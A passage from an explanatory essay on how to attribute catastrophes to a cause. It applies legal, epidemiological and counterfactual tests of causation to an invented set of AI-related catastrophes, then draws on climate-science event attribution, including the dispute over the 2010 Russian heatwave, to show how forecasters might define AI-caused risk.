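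"Without AI" is also vague. It could mean a world where nobody ever invented machine learning, or one like ours except that armies keep AI out of their command systems, and the number of avoided wars might differ between the two. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) raises the same problem about deaths from obesity. Better eating habits, gene therapy and liposuction would all reduce obesity, but with very different effects on mortality. A figure for the deaths that obesity causes therefore means little until someone specifies how people would stop being obese.

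The but-for test can also miss a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but her throw plainly broke it. The 15 wars that would have happened anyway could be similar. For example, AI-driven escalation might lead to a launch on Tuesday, when a border clash would otherwise have led to one a week later. Neither the AI nor the border clash passes the but-for test, so by that test neither caused the war.

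One repair is to include the date in the description of the event. AI was necessary for a war on that Tuesday, even if a war would have happened at some point without it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) similarly defines a cause of a disease as something without which the disease would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. By that definition, AI causes all 30 wars, and the estimate is 6%. But if we describe a war in too much detail, down to the minute of the first launch, almost everything that happened beforehand becomes one of its causes.

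A deadline can have the same effect as the repair. If AI brings a war forward from 2101 to 2100 or earlier, a forecaster asked about catastrophes by 2100 should count it even under the ordinary but-for test, because without AI the war would not have happened by then.

Legal scholars have a more general solution. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré through the philosopher J. L. Mackie to Richard Wright, who in 1985 defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). In the usual example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each fire, together with dry timber and wind, forms a set of conditions sufficient to destroy the house, and that set would not be sufficient without the fire. Both fires are therefore causes, although neither passes the but-for test.

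In the example, the AI-driven crisis, the weapons and the leaders' willingness to use them were together enough to start a war, but the weapons and the willingness were not enough without the crisis. So AI is a cause of all 30 wars. The border clash is not a cause, because the war had already begun by the time the clash would have triggered it. If the crisis and the clash had both acted on the same day, both would be causes.

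The test is hard to apply when we don't know which conditions are "sufficient" for an outcome. We know roughly what it takes to burn a house, but there is no known scientific law by which certain conditions guarantee that a president will order a nuclear strike. The test is also less reliable when one factor is much smaller than another. The encyclopedia describes a case in which one attacker stabs a victim fatally and another inflicts a lesser wound, and courts disagree about whether the second attacker caused the death. AI might play a similarly small part in a crisis that was already severe enough to cause a war.

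### When people make the final decision

Courts also have to limit how far back they trace causes, because but-for causes go back indefinitely. For example, England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required timber in Scotland and, according to the encyclopedia, Henry VIII's obesity. Lawyers use the term "proximate cause" for a cause that is close enough to the harm to count, but they have no agreed definition of "close enough".

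In Hart and Honoré's account, a free, informed and voluntary human act breaks the causal chain, and so does a freak coincidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who lights the fuse of a bomb beside a prison wall and leaves. The fuse goes out, a passing stranger relights it for fun, and the explosion kills a guard. Under the standard doctrine the first man did not legally cause the death, even though he expected it when he lit the fuse.

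Like that stranger, the people who release the pathogen in 20 of the futures act deliberately, so their decision breaks the chain from AI to the deaths. If a leader's order to launch also breaks it, only the 10 futures in which AI acts alone remain, and the estimate is 1%. But a leader who launches because a hostile missile seems minutes away is arguably acting under threat, and under the legal doctrine a coerced act doesn't break the chain. Counting the 15 wars that also pass the but-for test raises the estimate to 2.5%.

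Other courts treat a cause as proximate if the harm was foreseeable. Experts already list AI-assisted weapons among the risks of AI, so the pathogens would also count, and the estimate would return to 4.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's project gives AI models questions that use the term "proximate cause". A forecaster answering such a question could defend any of these figures.

Hart and Honoré's version suits a court deciding whom to punish, since the person who released the virus deserves more blame than a software company. It is less useful for predicting how many people will die, because most of the ways AI could do harm involve human choices.

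### How much of a contribution is enough

At the other extreme, a question might be worded so that AI counts as a cause whenever it played some part. The British standard of material contribution comes from *Wardlaw v Bonnington Castings*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1956. A steelworker had developed lung disease from silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of the dust. He won because that portion had materially contributed to his disease, although he could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without it.

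American courts have used a similar phrase, "substantial factor". It avoids the problem of the two fires mainly because it is too vague to produce a clearly wrong answer. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs's remark that it is "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand worries that under this test a court could hold someone responsible for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

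For AI, it is hard to set the minimum involvement that should count. In one of the 40 futures where AI supposedly plays no part, a minister might have used a chatbot to summarise a briefing before making a fatal mistake. As AI spreads through offices, armies and laboratories, fewer catastrophes will involve no AI at all. A forecaster who counts any involvement could eventually put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10%, which is the probability of a catastrophe from any cause.

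### Causes as equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to make such judgements precise. Their approach, which they set out in *Causes and Explanations* and revised in 2005, represents a story as variables linked by equations. For the 15 wars with a spare trigger, let A = 1 if AI speeds up the crisis and B = 1 if the border clash occurs. Let L and M record which of them actually leads to a launch, and let W = 1 if there is a war:

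L = A

M = 1 if B = 1 and L = 0

W = 1 if L = 1 or M = 1

In the actual events, A, B, L and W are all 1, and M is 0 because the AI-driven crisis came first. Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, we can change the suspected cause while holding any other variables at their actual values. If we hold M at 0 and set A to 0, L and W become 0, so AI is a cause of the war. If we set B to 0 instead, W stays at 1 whichever other variables we hold fixed, so the border clash is not a cause. Both results match the intuition about Suzy and Billy.

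But the verdict depends on including L and M in the model. Without them, the model has only one equation, in which W = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1. Setting A to 0 while B keeps its actual value of 1 doesn't prevent the war, so AI is no longer a cause, only part of a joint cause. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, we may also set B to 0, contrary to fact, so A and B are each causes.

Halpern admits that he has no convincing argument that any one definition is right. Halpern and Hitchcock go further in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) and conclude that judgements about what caused a particular event are subjective, because they depend on someone's choice of model. However, all three versions of the definition count every but-for cause as a cause. Under this theory, AI therefore causes at least 45 of the catastrophes, and the choice of model or version affects only the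 other 15.

### Why the shares can add to more than 100%

The but-for test also applies to the other causes in the example. Without nuclear weapons, none of the 30 wars would have happened, and without engineered pathogens, none of the 20 releases would have. The remaining 40 catastrophes have causes of their own, which we can treat as one group. AI is a but-for cause of 45 catastrophes, nuclear weapons of 30, engineered pathogens of 20 and the grouped causes of 40. These counts add up to 135, although the example has only 100 catastrophes, because some catastrophes have more than one but-for cause.

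The extra 35 appear because the 20 releases count under both AI and pathogens, and 15 of the wars count under both AI and nuclear weapons.

Epidemiologists have dealt with such sums for decades. Their attributable fraction, which climate scientists know as the fraction of attributable risk, is the share of cases that would disappear without a given factor:

(P(event) − P(event without the factor)) / P(event)

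For AI in the example, this is (10% − 5.5%) / 10% = 45%. Rothman and Greenland apply the idea to hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year.

| | Don't drink | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smoke | 4 | 12 |

If people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two percentages add up to 142% because cases that required both smoking and drinking are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland conclude that such a sum "has no upper limit".

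Published estimates can also add up to more than 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* notes that the shares for the known risk factors of ischaemic heart disease would add up to almost 270%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces the history of a famous table of the causes of cancer by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto. Their best estimates in 1981 added up to 97%, and readers took them as parts of a single whole. Peto published the table again four years later with nearly the same estimates, but added a line giving the total as "200 or more", because a cancer can have several causes and many were still unknown.

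The figures overlap because some catastrophes can be prevented in more than one way. Either keeping AI away from would-be terrorists or effectively controlling dangerous pathogens would prevent all 20 releases, so each policy should be credited with all 20, but doing both would still prevent only 20. Removing AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would prevent 60 catastrophes, not the 95 obtained by adding their separate figures.

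Shares can add up to more than 100% because one catastrophe can have several causes. If nuclear weapons account for 30 out of 100 catastrophes, pathogens for 20 and other causes for 40, AI could still account for more than the remaining 10. According to Rothman and Greenland, critics in the 1970s overlooked this when they disputed a claim that occupational exposures caused up to 40% of cancers. The critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and found too little left over. Their argument was invalid, although the claim may still have been too high.

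Sums can also be too low. When two causes are each enough alone, neither passes the but-for test, and the catastrophe may not be counted under any cause. Levine reports that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the factor, from etiologic cases, in which the factor played a causal part. In the example, AI has 45 excess cases and 60 etiologic cases. Attributable fractions measure excess cases and usually understate the number of etiologic cases, often greatly.

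### Dividing the total

Some people still want shares that add up to 100%, for example to divide a budget or a liability. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) describes two ways to get them. One is to imagine removing the causes one at a time and credit each with the cases that disappear when it is removed. The result depends on the order of removal, so the other method averages over every possible order. This average is an application of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

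| Cause | But-for | AI removed first, nuclear weapons second | AI removed last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | 45 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 30 | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Other causes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 135 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

AI's average of 27.5 consists of the 10 catastrophes it causes alone, half of the 20 releases and half of the 15 wars that needed it. Shapley proved that only this method satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and a cause's share in two problems combined is the sum of its shares in each.

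These conditions assume that every order of removal deserves equal weight. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) instead divides the total according to the sequence in which the causes act. The Shapley shares also depend on how finely we list the causes. If we add "people who want to kill millions" as a separate cause of the 20 releases, AI's share of them falls from half to a third, and its total falls from 27.5 to about 24.2, although the danger is unchanged.

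A larger problem is that 27.5 doesn't predict the result of any policy. Getting rid of AI would prevent 45 catastrophes if nuclear weapons and pathogens remained, and 10 if they were already gone. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued that dividing causation among factors that act together is meaningless, both for understanding the process and for predicting the effect of an intervention. That seems right for risk forecasts, though a court dividing damages between two defendants has to choose some split.

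One can also count each combination of causes separately, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does for deaths from oesophageal cancer. The fractions for five risk factors originally added up to 115.8%. With combinations counted separately, the factors' separate effects account for 41.9% of deaths, pairs of factors for 25.1%, larger combinations for under 8%, and other causes for about a quarter. In the example, the same approach gives 10 catastrophes from AI alone, 20 from AI with pathogens, 15 from AI with nuclear weapons, 15 for which nuclear weapons were necessary but AI was not, and 40 from other causes. These add up to 100, and the sum of the first three is the 45 that removing AI would prevent.

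### How people pick "the" cause

Risk questions rarely specify any of these tests, so respondents must rely on their ordinary sense of what causes what. In one experiment, people read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, but people agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

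In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain such results by the alternatives that people consider. To judge whether something was a cause, people imagine what would have happened without it. Norms, which cover both what is usual and what is right, influence which changes seem worth imagining. People more naturally imagine the professor following the rule than the assistant giving up a permitted habit.

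Those judgements concerned past events, whereas forecasters must judge future ones. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne et al., 2021) found in four experiments with videos that people still more often chose the factor that violated a norm as the cause of a future outcome. The last experiment showed that this effect did not arise mainly from seeing the factor as an agent, so it might extend to AI even among people who regard AI as a mere tool. Timing also matters, because when two people do the same thing one after the other, observers tend to name the later one as the cause. This tendency almost disappears if only the earlier person broke a rule.

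Researchers disagree about what drives these choices. *Two types of typicality* (2012) reports experiments in which causal judgements about people followed responsibility, which did not fit the usual view that people pick out what is statistically abnormal. If people do pick out what is unusual, survey respondents will name AI less often as it becomes an ordinary part of laboratories and armies, and their estimates of the risk "caused by AI" could fall even though the danger stays the same. If people pick out what is blameworthy, respondents could keep naming AI as the cause for as long as they blame its developers.

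None of these experiments asked about AI catastrophes, but judgments of blame could lead two respondents with the same beliefs about what will happen to give different answers. Someone who sees AI as a neutral tool and the terrorists as criminals would leave out the 20 releases, and if she also blames the leaders for the wars, she would answer 1%. Someone who thinks it reckless to sell a model that can design viruses would count the releases and answer at least 3%. People who disapprove of how companies develop AI may also expect more catastrophes, so their disapproval could raise both the number they expect and the share they attribute to AI.

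Many philosophers would reject the choice. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (Bebb and Beebee) describes an egalitarian view in which every factor an effect depends on is equally a cause. On this view, the electricity powering a laptop causes an email to be sent just as much as the person who clicks the button does. Someone who holds this view should count all 45 but-for cases. Writing "proximate cause" into the question might not help other respondents much, because *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro 2021) uses the same psychological findings to explain how courts apply that term.

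### AI as a risk factor

Toby Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it increases existential risk by making other dangers worse. He measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. His main example is war between great powers. He puts existential risk this century at about one in six and thinks eliminating such wars might remove as much as a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points. That could make great-power war as important as all natural risks combined.

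In the example, AI is a direct danger in 10 futures and a risk factor in others. Removing AI would also prevent 35 catastrophes that involve pathogens or nuclear weapons, which make up more than three-quarters of its but-for total. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI could be a risk factor through its effects on the balance of power and on information security. Their argument doesn't depend on AI that matches human abilities in every area. But they propose it as a hypothesis and map possible causal routes, so it supports including such cases in a question more than any particular estimate.

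Questions that require AI to be the direct cause leave these cases out. Statistics on causes of death have a similar gap. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death to one "proximal" cause, and *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that this makes the causes look independent, as if removing one would prevent exactly the deaths listed under it. If we list each catastrophe under its most direct cause, 10 fall under AI, 20 under pathogens, 30 under nuclear weapons and 40 under other causes. These add up to 100, but removing AI would prevent 45 catastrophes, including 35 listed under other causes.

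Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans die soon after powerful AI arrives. He attributed nearly half of that chance to dangers such as more destructive wars, and a question about deaths that AI directly causes might also leave out that part.

A risk factor may also leave no evidence in any single case. Nuclear war occurs in 30 of the 1,000 futures and would have occurred in 15 of them without AI, so AI doubles its probability. But the survivors of one of these wars might never learn whether the border clash would have led to a launch anyway. If a war counted only with proof that it would not have happened without AI, probably none of the 30 would count, and the forecaster's 4.5% would fall to 3%. Courts facing similar uncertainty sometimes ask whether the defendant's act was necessary for the harm to be as likely as it was. By that standard, AI counts as a cause of all 30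 wars, and the estimate is 6%.

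## How climate science attributes events to one cause among many

Europe had hot summers long before anyone burned much coal, so climate scientists can't prove that a particular heatwave would not have happened in a cooler world. In *Liability for climate change* (2003), Myles Allen of Oxford University asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. He introduced a method that estimates how much greenhouse gases raised an event's probability, without trying to settle whether they caused it.

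Climate scientists call this event attribution, and Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, breaks it into steps. Weather never repeats exactly, so scientists begin by turning the event into a class of events, such as any July in which western Russia is at least 5°C hotter than normal. They run a climate model many times under present conditions and count how often an event of that class occurs. This gives its present probability, p1. Then they take human influence out of the model, by lowering the greenhouse gases and often by cooling the sea surface to match, and count again. The result is p0, the probability in a world without human-caused warming. Two formulas compare the worlds, and the second is the epidemiologists' attributable fraction written with p0 and p1:

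Risk ratio = p1 / p0

Fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 / p1

Suppose the event occurs in 40 of 1,000 simulated years with warming and in 10 of 1,000 without it. The risk ratio is 4 and the fraction of attributable risk is 75%, because 30 of the 40 events are extra. Once the ratio is large, further increases barely change the fraction. A ratio of 10 gives 90%, and a ratio of 100 gives 99%.

The rarer the event, the more years scientists have to simulate, so they need a model that takes little compute to run. Shepherd warns that such a model may be too coarse to produce a believable version of the event.

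An early test was the European summer of 2003, in which heat killed more than 70,000 people. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, chose a threshold for average summer temperature that Europe had passed in 2003 but in no other year since records began in 1851. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of passing it, which puts the attributable fraction at 50% or more. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives their best estimate of the risk ratio as 4, while an Oxford University slide about the study gives 6 to 10. The disagreement looks smaller when these ratios are converted to attributable fractions of 75% and 83% to 90%.

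Estimates for rain can be much less certain. Pall and colleagues (2011) studied the floods in England and Wales in autumn 2000. Greenhouse gases had raised the flood risk by over 20% in nine-tenths of their model results, and by over 90% in two-thirds of them. Those increases correspond to attributable fractions of at least 17% and 47%.

### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010 a stationary area of high pressure settled over western Russia, and temperatures stayed more than 5°C above average for over a month. About 55,000 people died, Russia's crop production fell by a quarter, and the economy lost more than $15 billion. Two groups of scientists then published seemingly opposite explanations for the heat wave.

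Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011), in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural. They found no July warming in the region between 1880 and 2009 (the trend was −0.1°C over the 130 years). They also ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the actual sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010. On average the models produced nothing like the heatwave, although a few individual runs produced something similar by chance. According to CIRES, a Colorado research institute where several of the team worked, Dole compared searching for a human influence to trying to hear a quiet conversation under a noisy fan.

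*The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011) explains how Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated the number of heat records to expect in Moscow. They fitted a smooth curve to the city's July temperatures since 1880 and added random variation to it 100,000 times. In these simulations, the last decade had five times as many new heat records as it would have had in a stable climate. One in five of those records would have happened anyway, so they estimated an 80% probability (1 − 1/5) that the 2010 record was due to warming. They said this contradicted Dole and colleagues.

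Part of the dispute was about a correction in the temperature data that Dole and colleagues used. The correction was applied automatically to account for cities being warmer than the countryside. For Moscow, it subtracted 1.8°C from the warming in every month, although the city's extra heat occurs mostly in winter. Summers had warmed by about 1.7°C before the correction, so subtracting 1.8°C turned a strong July warming into a slight cooling. Satellite readings, which don't depend on city weather stations, showed that a large area around Moscow had warmed by 1.4°C between 1979 and 2009, three times the global average.

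Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, argued that there was no real contradiction, because one group had asked about the size of the heatwave and the other about its frequency. They compared 1,600 model runs of the 1960s with 1,200 of the 2000s. In the 1960s a July as extreme as 2010 came once in 99 years, and in the 2000s once in 33 years. So p0 is 1/99 and p1 is 1/33, the risk ratio is 3, and

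1 − (1/99) / (1/33) = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 67%

In the same simulations, a once-in-33-years heatwave was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. The actual heatwave was more than 5°C above average, so warming accounted for less than a fifth of the excess temperature but two-thirds of the probability of such a heatwave.

| Study | What it estimated | Result | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
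| Dole and colleagues | How much warming added to the heat | Little; mainly natural | Not estimated |
| Rahmstorf and Coumou | How often Moscow sets a July heat record | Five times as often | 80% |
| Otto and colleagues, from observations | How often the region is as hot as in July 2010 | Once in 250 years instead of 1,000 | 75% |
| Otto and colleagues, from a model | The same, for a combined index of heat and air pressure | Once in 33 years instead of 99 | 67% |

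A small shift in temperature can change the odds this much because extremes lie in the thin tail of a distribution. Shepherd gives a rule for a bell curve that moves by a small amount. If an event lies k standard deviations from the average, then

relative change in frequency ≈ k² × relative change in magnitude

For an event three standard deviations above the mean, k² is 9, so warming that supplies 1% of the excess heat would make an event of that size about 9% more frequent.

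The different questions explain only part of the disagreement, because the two earlier groups also disagreed about whether July in western Russia had warmed. Dole and colleagues believed it had not warmed since 1880. If they were right, warming would probably not have made heatwaves more frequent or larger. Otto and colleagues found a clear local trend only after starting in 1950 and relating the region's temperatures to the global average. They also had to correct a model that ran 3°C too hot, and they call their results illustrative. Their p0 describes the 1960s, when humans had already warmed the planet a little, and their 67% is the share due to four decades of warming, whatever caused it. Rahmstorf and Coumou's 80% likewise measures the effect of local warming, not directly of greenhouse gases.

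### How the definition of the event moves the result

Scientists have considerable freedom in choosing the area, duration and threshold that define an event. *Climate Extreme Event Attribution* (2019) notes that different choices of region and risk measure can produce very different return periods, the average time between events of the same size.

The share of heat deaths attributed to human influence can depend on the area used to define the event. McSweeney (2016), in *Study links heatwave deaths in London and Paris to climate change*, reports that in the summer of 2003 human influence accounted for 506 of 735 heat deaths in Paris (69%), but only 64 of 315 in London (20%), where the heat was less extreme. Duration matters too. According to the Oxford slide, the result of Stott and colleagues applies only to averages over a whole season and a large region, so a hot week in one town needs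 its own estimate.

An invented example shows the effect of the threshold. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and warming shifts the whole curve up by 2°C.

| July temperature, compared with the old average | Without warming (p0) | With warming (p1) | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above −2°C | 84% | 98% | 1.2 | 14% |
| Above +2°C | 16% | 50% | 3.2 | 68% |
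| Above +4°C | 2.3% | 16% | 7.0 | 86% |
| Above +6°C | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 94% |

The climate and the amount of warming are the same in every row, so a scientist who wanted a dramatic fraction could get one by choosing a high threshold. Rahmstorf and Coumou define the event as a new record of any size, which makes their fraction sensitive to the length of the data series instead. In a stable climate, new records become rarer as the series gets longer, so warming accounts for a slightly larger share of the chance of a new record after 130 years of data than after 100.

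Choosing the event after it has happened also introduces bias. Otto and colleagues estimated from observations that a July as hot as 2010's should now occur once in 250 years. But they, like Dole and colleagues, chose the region because it had been so hot. The region covers less than 1% of the world's land, and with more than a hundred regions of that size, an equally rare event could happen somewhere every few years. Stott and colleagues left the summer of 2003 itself out of their analysis to avoid this bias.

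### Necessary and sufficient causes

In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) criticize attribution studies for rarely defining "cause", and propose two probabilities to define it. The probability of necessity, which quantifies the but-for test, is the chance that an event would not have happened without a given factor, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the factor would have produced the event, given that neither occurred.

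In one example, a man fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits someone a kilometre away. Without the shot, the victim would have been unharmed, so the probability of necessity is close to 100%. But a shot fired at random almost never hits anyone at that distance, so the probability of sufficiency is close to zero.

Both can be calculated from p0 and p1 if the factor comes from outside the system and never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened:

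Probability of necessity = 1 − p0 / p1

Probability of sufficiency = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

The first formula is the fraction of attributable risk. Applying the Russian model results to 9,900 imaginary Julys shows where the second comes from. Without the recent warming, 100 of them would have a heatwave like that of 2010, and with it 300 would. Warming is therefore necessary for 200 of the 300 heatwaves, or 67%. In the cooler climate, 9,800 Julys would have no such heatwave, and warming would cause a heatwave in only 200 of them, or 2%.

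Sea temperatures are a more extreme case. In 2023 and 2024, the global average jumped far above its previous record. *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* estimates that such a jump would happen once in 512 years even at the current rate of warming. It would have been impossible without human-caused warming.

| Event | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
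| A Russian July like that of 2010 | 67% | 2% |
| The ocean temperature jump of 2023–2024 | 100% | 0.2% |
| A July above −2°C, in the invented example | 14% | 86% |

The last row shows the reverse pattern. Warming almost guarantees that a July won't be unusually cold by the old standard, but most Julys wouldn't have been unusually cold without warming either.

Hannart and colleagues argue that courts care about necessity, and that a civil court requires the probability of necessity to exceed 50%. A policymaker who wants to reduce shootings needs sufficiency, meaning assurance that a policy will reduce them. A total ban on gun sales would be sufficient, but it may not be necessary, because tighter regulation might also work.

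The assumption that the factor never prevents an event matters because warming could also shift the winds in a way that averts some heatwaves while creating others. In the Russian example, if warming averted all 100 of the old heatwaves and created 300 new ones, it would have been necessary for every heatwave in the warmer climate, yet the formula would still give 67%. Otto and colleagues may have had a similar concern when they reworded Rahmstorf and Coumou's conclusion. They preferred to say that 80% of the current risk was attributable to warming, rather than that there was an 80% probability that this record would not have occurred without warming.

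### Taking the weather as given

Climate models are much better at predicting changes in heat and moisture than changes in winds. Basic physics shows that air can hold about 7% more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, but models disagree about where storm tracks and areas of high pressure will move. *Attribution of climate extreme events* (Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd, 2015) therefore proposes taking the weather pattern as given and asking what warming added to it. Shepherd calls this the storyline approach and compares it to an accident investigation, in which experts trace each factor that contributed to a particular crash.

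If an extreme event E needs a certain weather pattern D, then

P(E) = P(D) × P(E if D)

The probabilistic approach estimates how warming changes the whole product. The storyline approach assumes that the pattern is as common as before and estimates only the change in the last term or in the severity of the event. A study of the 2011 Texas drought and heatwave, which Shepherd considers a model example of the storyline approach, attributed about 0.7°C, or 20% of the excess heat, to human influence. Most of the rest came from a lack of rain linked to Pacific sea temperatures.

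European forecasters used a weather model to estimate how an unusually warm sea affected Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012. They reran their forecasts with the sea off the American coast 1°C to 1.5°C cooler, close to its usual temperature. The storm took almost the same path, but the warmer sea had given it stronger winds and 35% more rain. Trenberth and colleagues attribute only a third to a half of the extra warmth to people, so the full 35% can't be attributed to them. They add that global warming had raised the sea level by about 19 cm, and that the subway might not have flooded without these changes. The subway claim is plausible, but nobody had simulated flooding in the tunnels. Shepherd also points out that almost any change to a simulation of an extreme storm will tend to weaken it, so a careful study also changes the sea temperature in the opposite direction.

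Researchers using the two approaches openly disagreed about a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. Martin Hoerling, who had also worked on the Russian study, and his colleagues concluded that climate change had probably made five days of such heavy September rain less likely. A local newspaper carried the headline "Climate change not to blame for 2013 Colorado floods". Trenberth and colleagues accepted that the weather pattern was rare and that climate change had played no discernible part in creating it. But they traced the water to an area of the Pacific off Mexico more than 1°C warmer than usual, and argued that the record moisture probably would not have been there without warming. They also thought Hoerling's model was too coarse to reproduce the flood.

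Lloyd and Oreskes (2019), in the published lecture *Climate Change Attribution*, report that a later study combined both approaches, using a more detailed model, and found that greenhouse gases had increased rainfall in the week of the flood by 30%. This supports Trenberth and colleagues on the flood's severity but doesn't by itself refute Hoerling on frequency, because a kind of storm can become both rarer and wetter. The newspaper headline was wrong to present an estimate of frequency as a conclusion about blame.

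Peter Stott and other supporters of the probabilistic approach object that the frequency of the weather pattern can't be left out. Suppose warming doubles the chance of a flood under a certain pattern from 10% to 20%, but halves how often the pattern occurs, from 10% of autumns to 5%. The chance of such a flood in any autumn stays at 1%. A storyline study would report a doubling, even though a town deciding how high to build its flood wall would have no reason to change its plans.

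Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd (2019), in *Severe Weather Event Attribution*, reply that this argument relies on models of atmospheric circulation, while storylines are meant for cases in which scientists don't trust those models. The probabilistic approach usually starts by assuming that warming had no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. If the evidence about winds is poor, a study will tend to detect no effect even when there is one.

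So each approach is prone to a different error. Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, argue that neither is absolutely right or wrong, because how much society should worry about each error depends on the context. Stott and his colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to spend money preparing for disasters that don't come. Lloyd and Oreskes think scientists have paid too little attention to the harm from missed effects, such as when a town fails to prepare. They are right that a strict standard of proof is also a choice about which mistake to risk. But that choice affects only what to conclude from weak evidence, and designing the flood wall still requires an estimate of how often floods occur, however uncertain.

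### From weather to deaths and damage

To attribute deaths to warming, researchers estimate how hot a city would have been without it, then use records of how mortality rises with temperature to calculate how many people would have died. For Paris in 2003, they estimated 229 deaths instead of 735, which means warming more than tripled the toll.

Scientists can now estimate within days how many deaths climate change contributed to. Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated in July 2025 that ten days of heat had just killed about 2,300 people in 12 European cities, and that about 1,500 of them, or 65%, would not have died without climate change. They calculated both figures from temperatures and past mortality patterns, without waiting for death certificates, so a city that had since become better at protecting old people could have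 had fewer deaths than they estimated.

Multiplying a death toll by the fraction of attributable risk is reasonable for harm that happens only when a threshold is passed, such as a flood coming over a wall. For heatwaves, it can overstate the deaths caused by climate change. For Russia in 2010, it would give 67% of 55,000, or about 37,000 deaths. This assumes that a world without climate change would have had no heatwave deaths in two cases out of three, when it would often have had a slightly milder heatwave. If the same July had been 1°C cooler, many of the 37,000 might still have died.

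Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin took up Allen's question about lawsuits in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025). They calculated how much cooler the world would have been without one company's emissions, then how much less extreme heat each region would have had and how much more its economy would have grown. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses between 1991 and 2020. The range is wide because each step in the calculation adds uncertainty. A court must still decide whether a company is legally responsible for emissions from fuel that its customers burned.

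### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice AI forecasters could borrow from climate science is to state two probabilities for one clearly defined event, the first for the world as it is and the second for a specified world without AI. In the invented example of 1,000 futures, nuclear war occurs in 30 with AI and in 15 without it. The risk ratio is 2 and the attributable fraction is 50%. The probability of sufficiency is only 15 in 985, or about 1.5%, so someone could consistently think both that AI would be to blame for half of all nuclear wars and that it would almost certainly not lead to one.

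The dispute over the Russian heat wave also has a direct parallel in AI risk. AI might make a war much more likely but add little to the death toll once the war begins, or the reverse. Respondents asked only about deaths "due to AI" can't tell whether to count every death in a war that AI made more likely, or only the deaths that AI added. Two forecasters who expect the same wars could therefore give very different answers, as Dole and Rahmstorf did.

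Researchers could apply the storyline approach to nuclear risk by taking a crisis between nuclear powers as given and asking how an AI warning system would change the chance of a launch. They would not need to estimate how often such crises will occur. The answer would be narrower and perhaps easier to defend, but it would be open to Stott's objection, because AI could also make crises more or less frequent.

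The fraction of attributable risk doesn't measure how likely an AI takeover is, and that is the outcome that worries many AI researchers most. AI systems can't take over a world that has no AI, so p0 is zero and the fraction is 100%, whether the chance of a takeover is one in two or one in a million. As with the jump in ocean temperatures, a fraction of 100% means only that the event couldn't happen without the cause.

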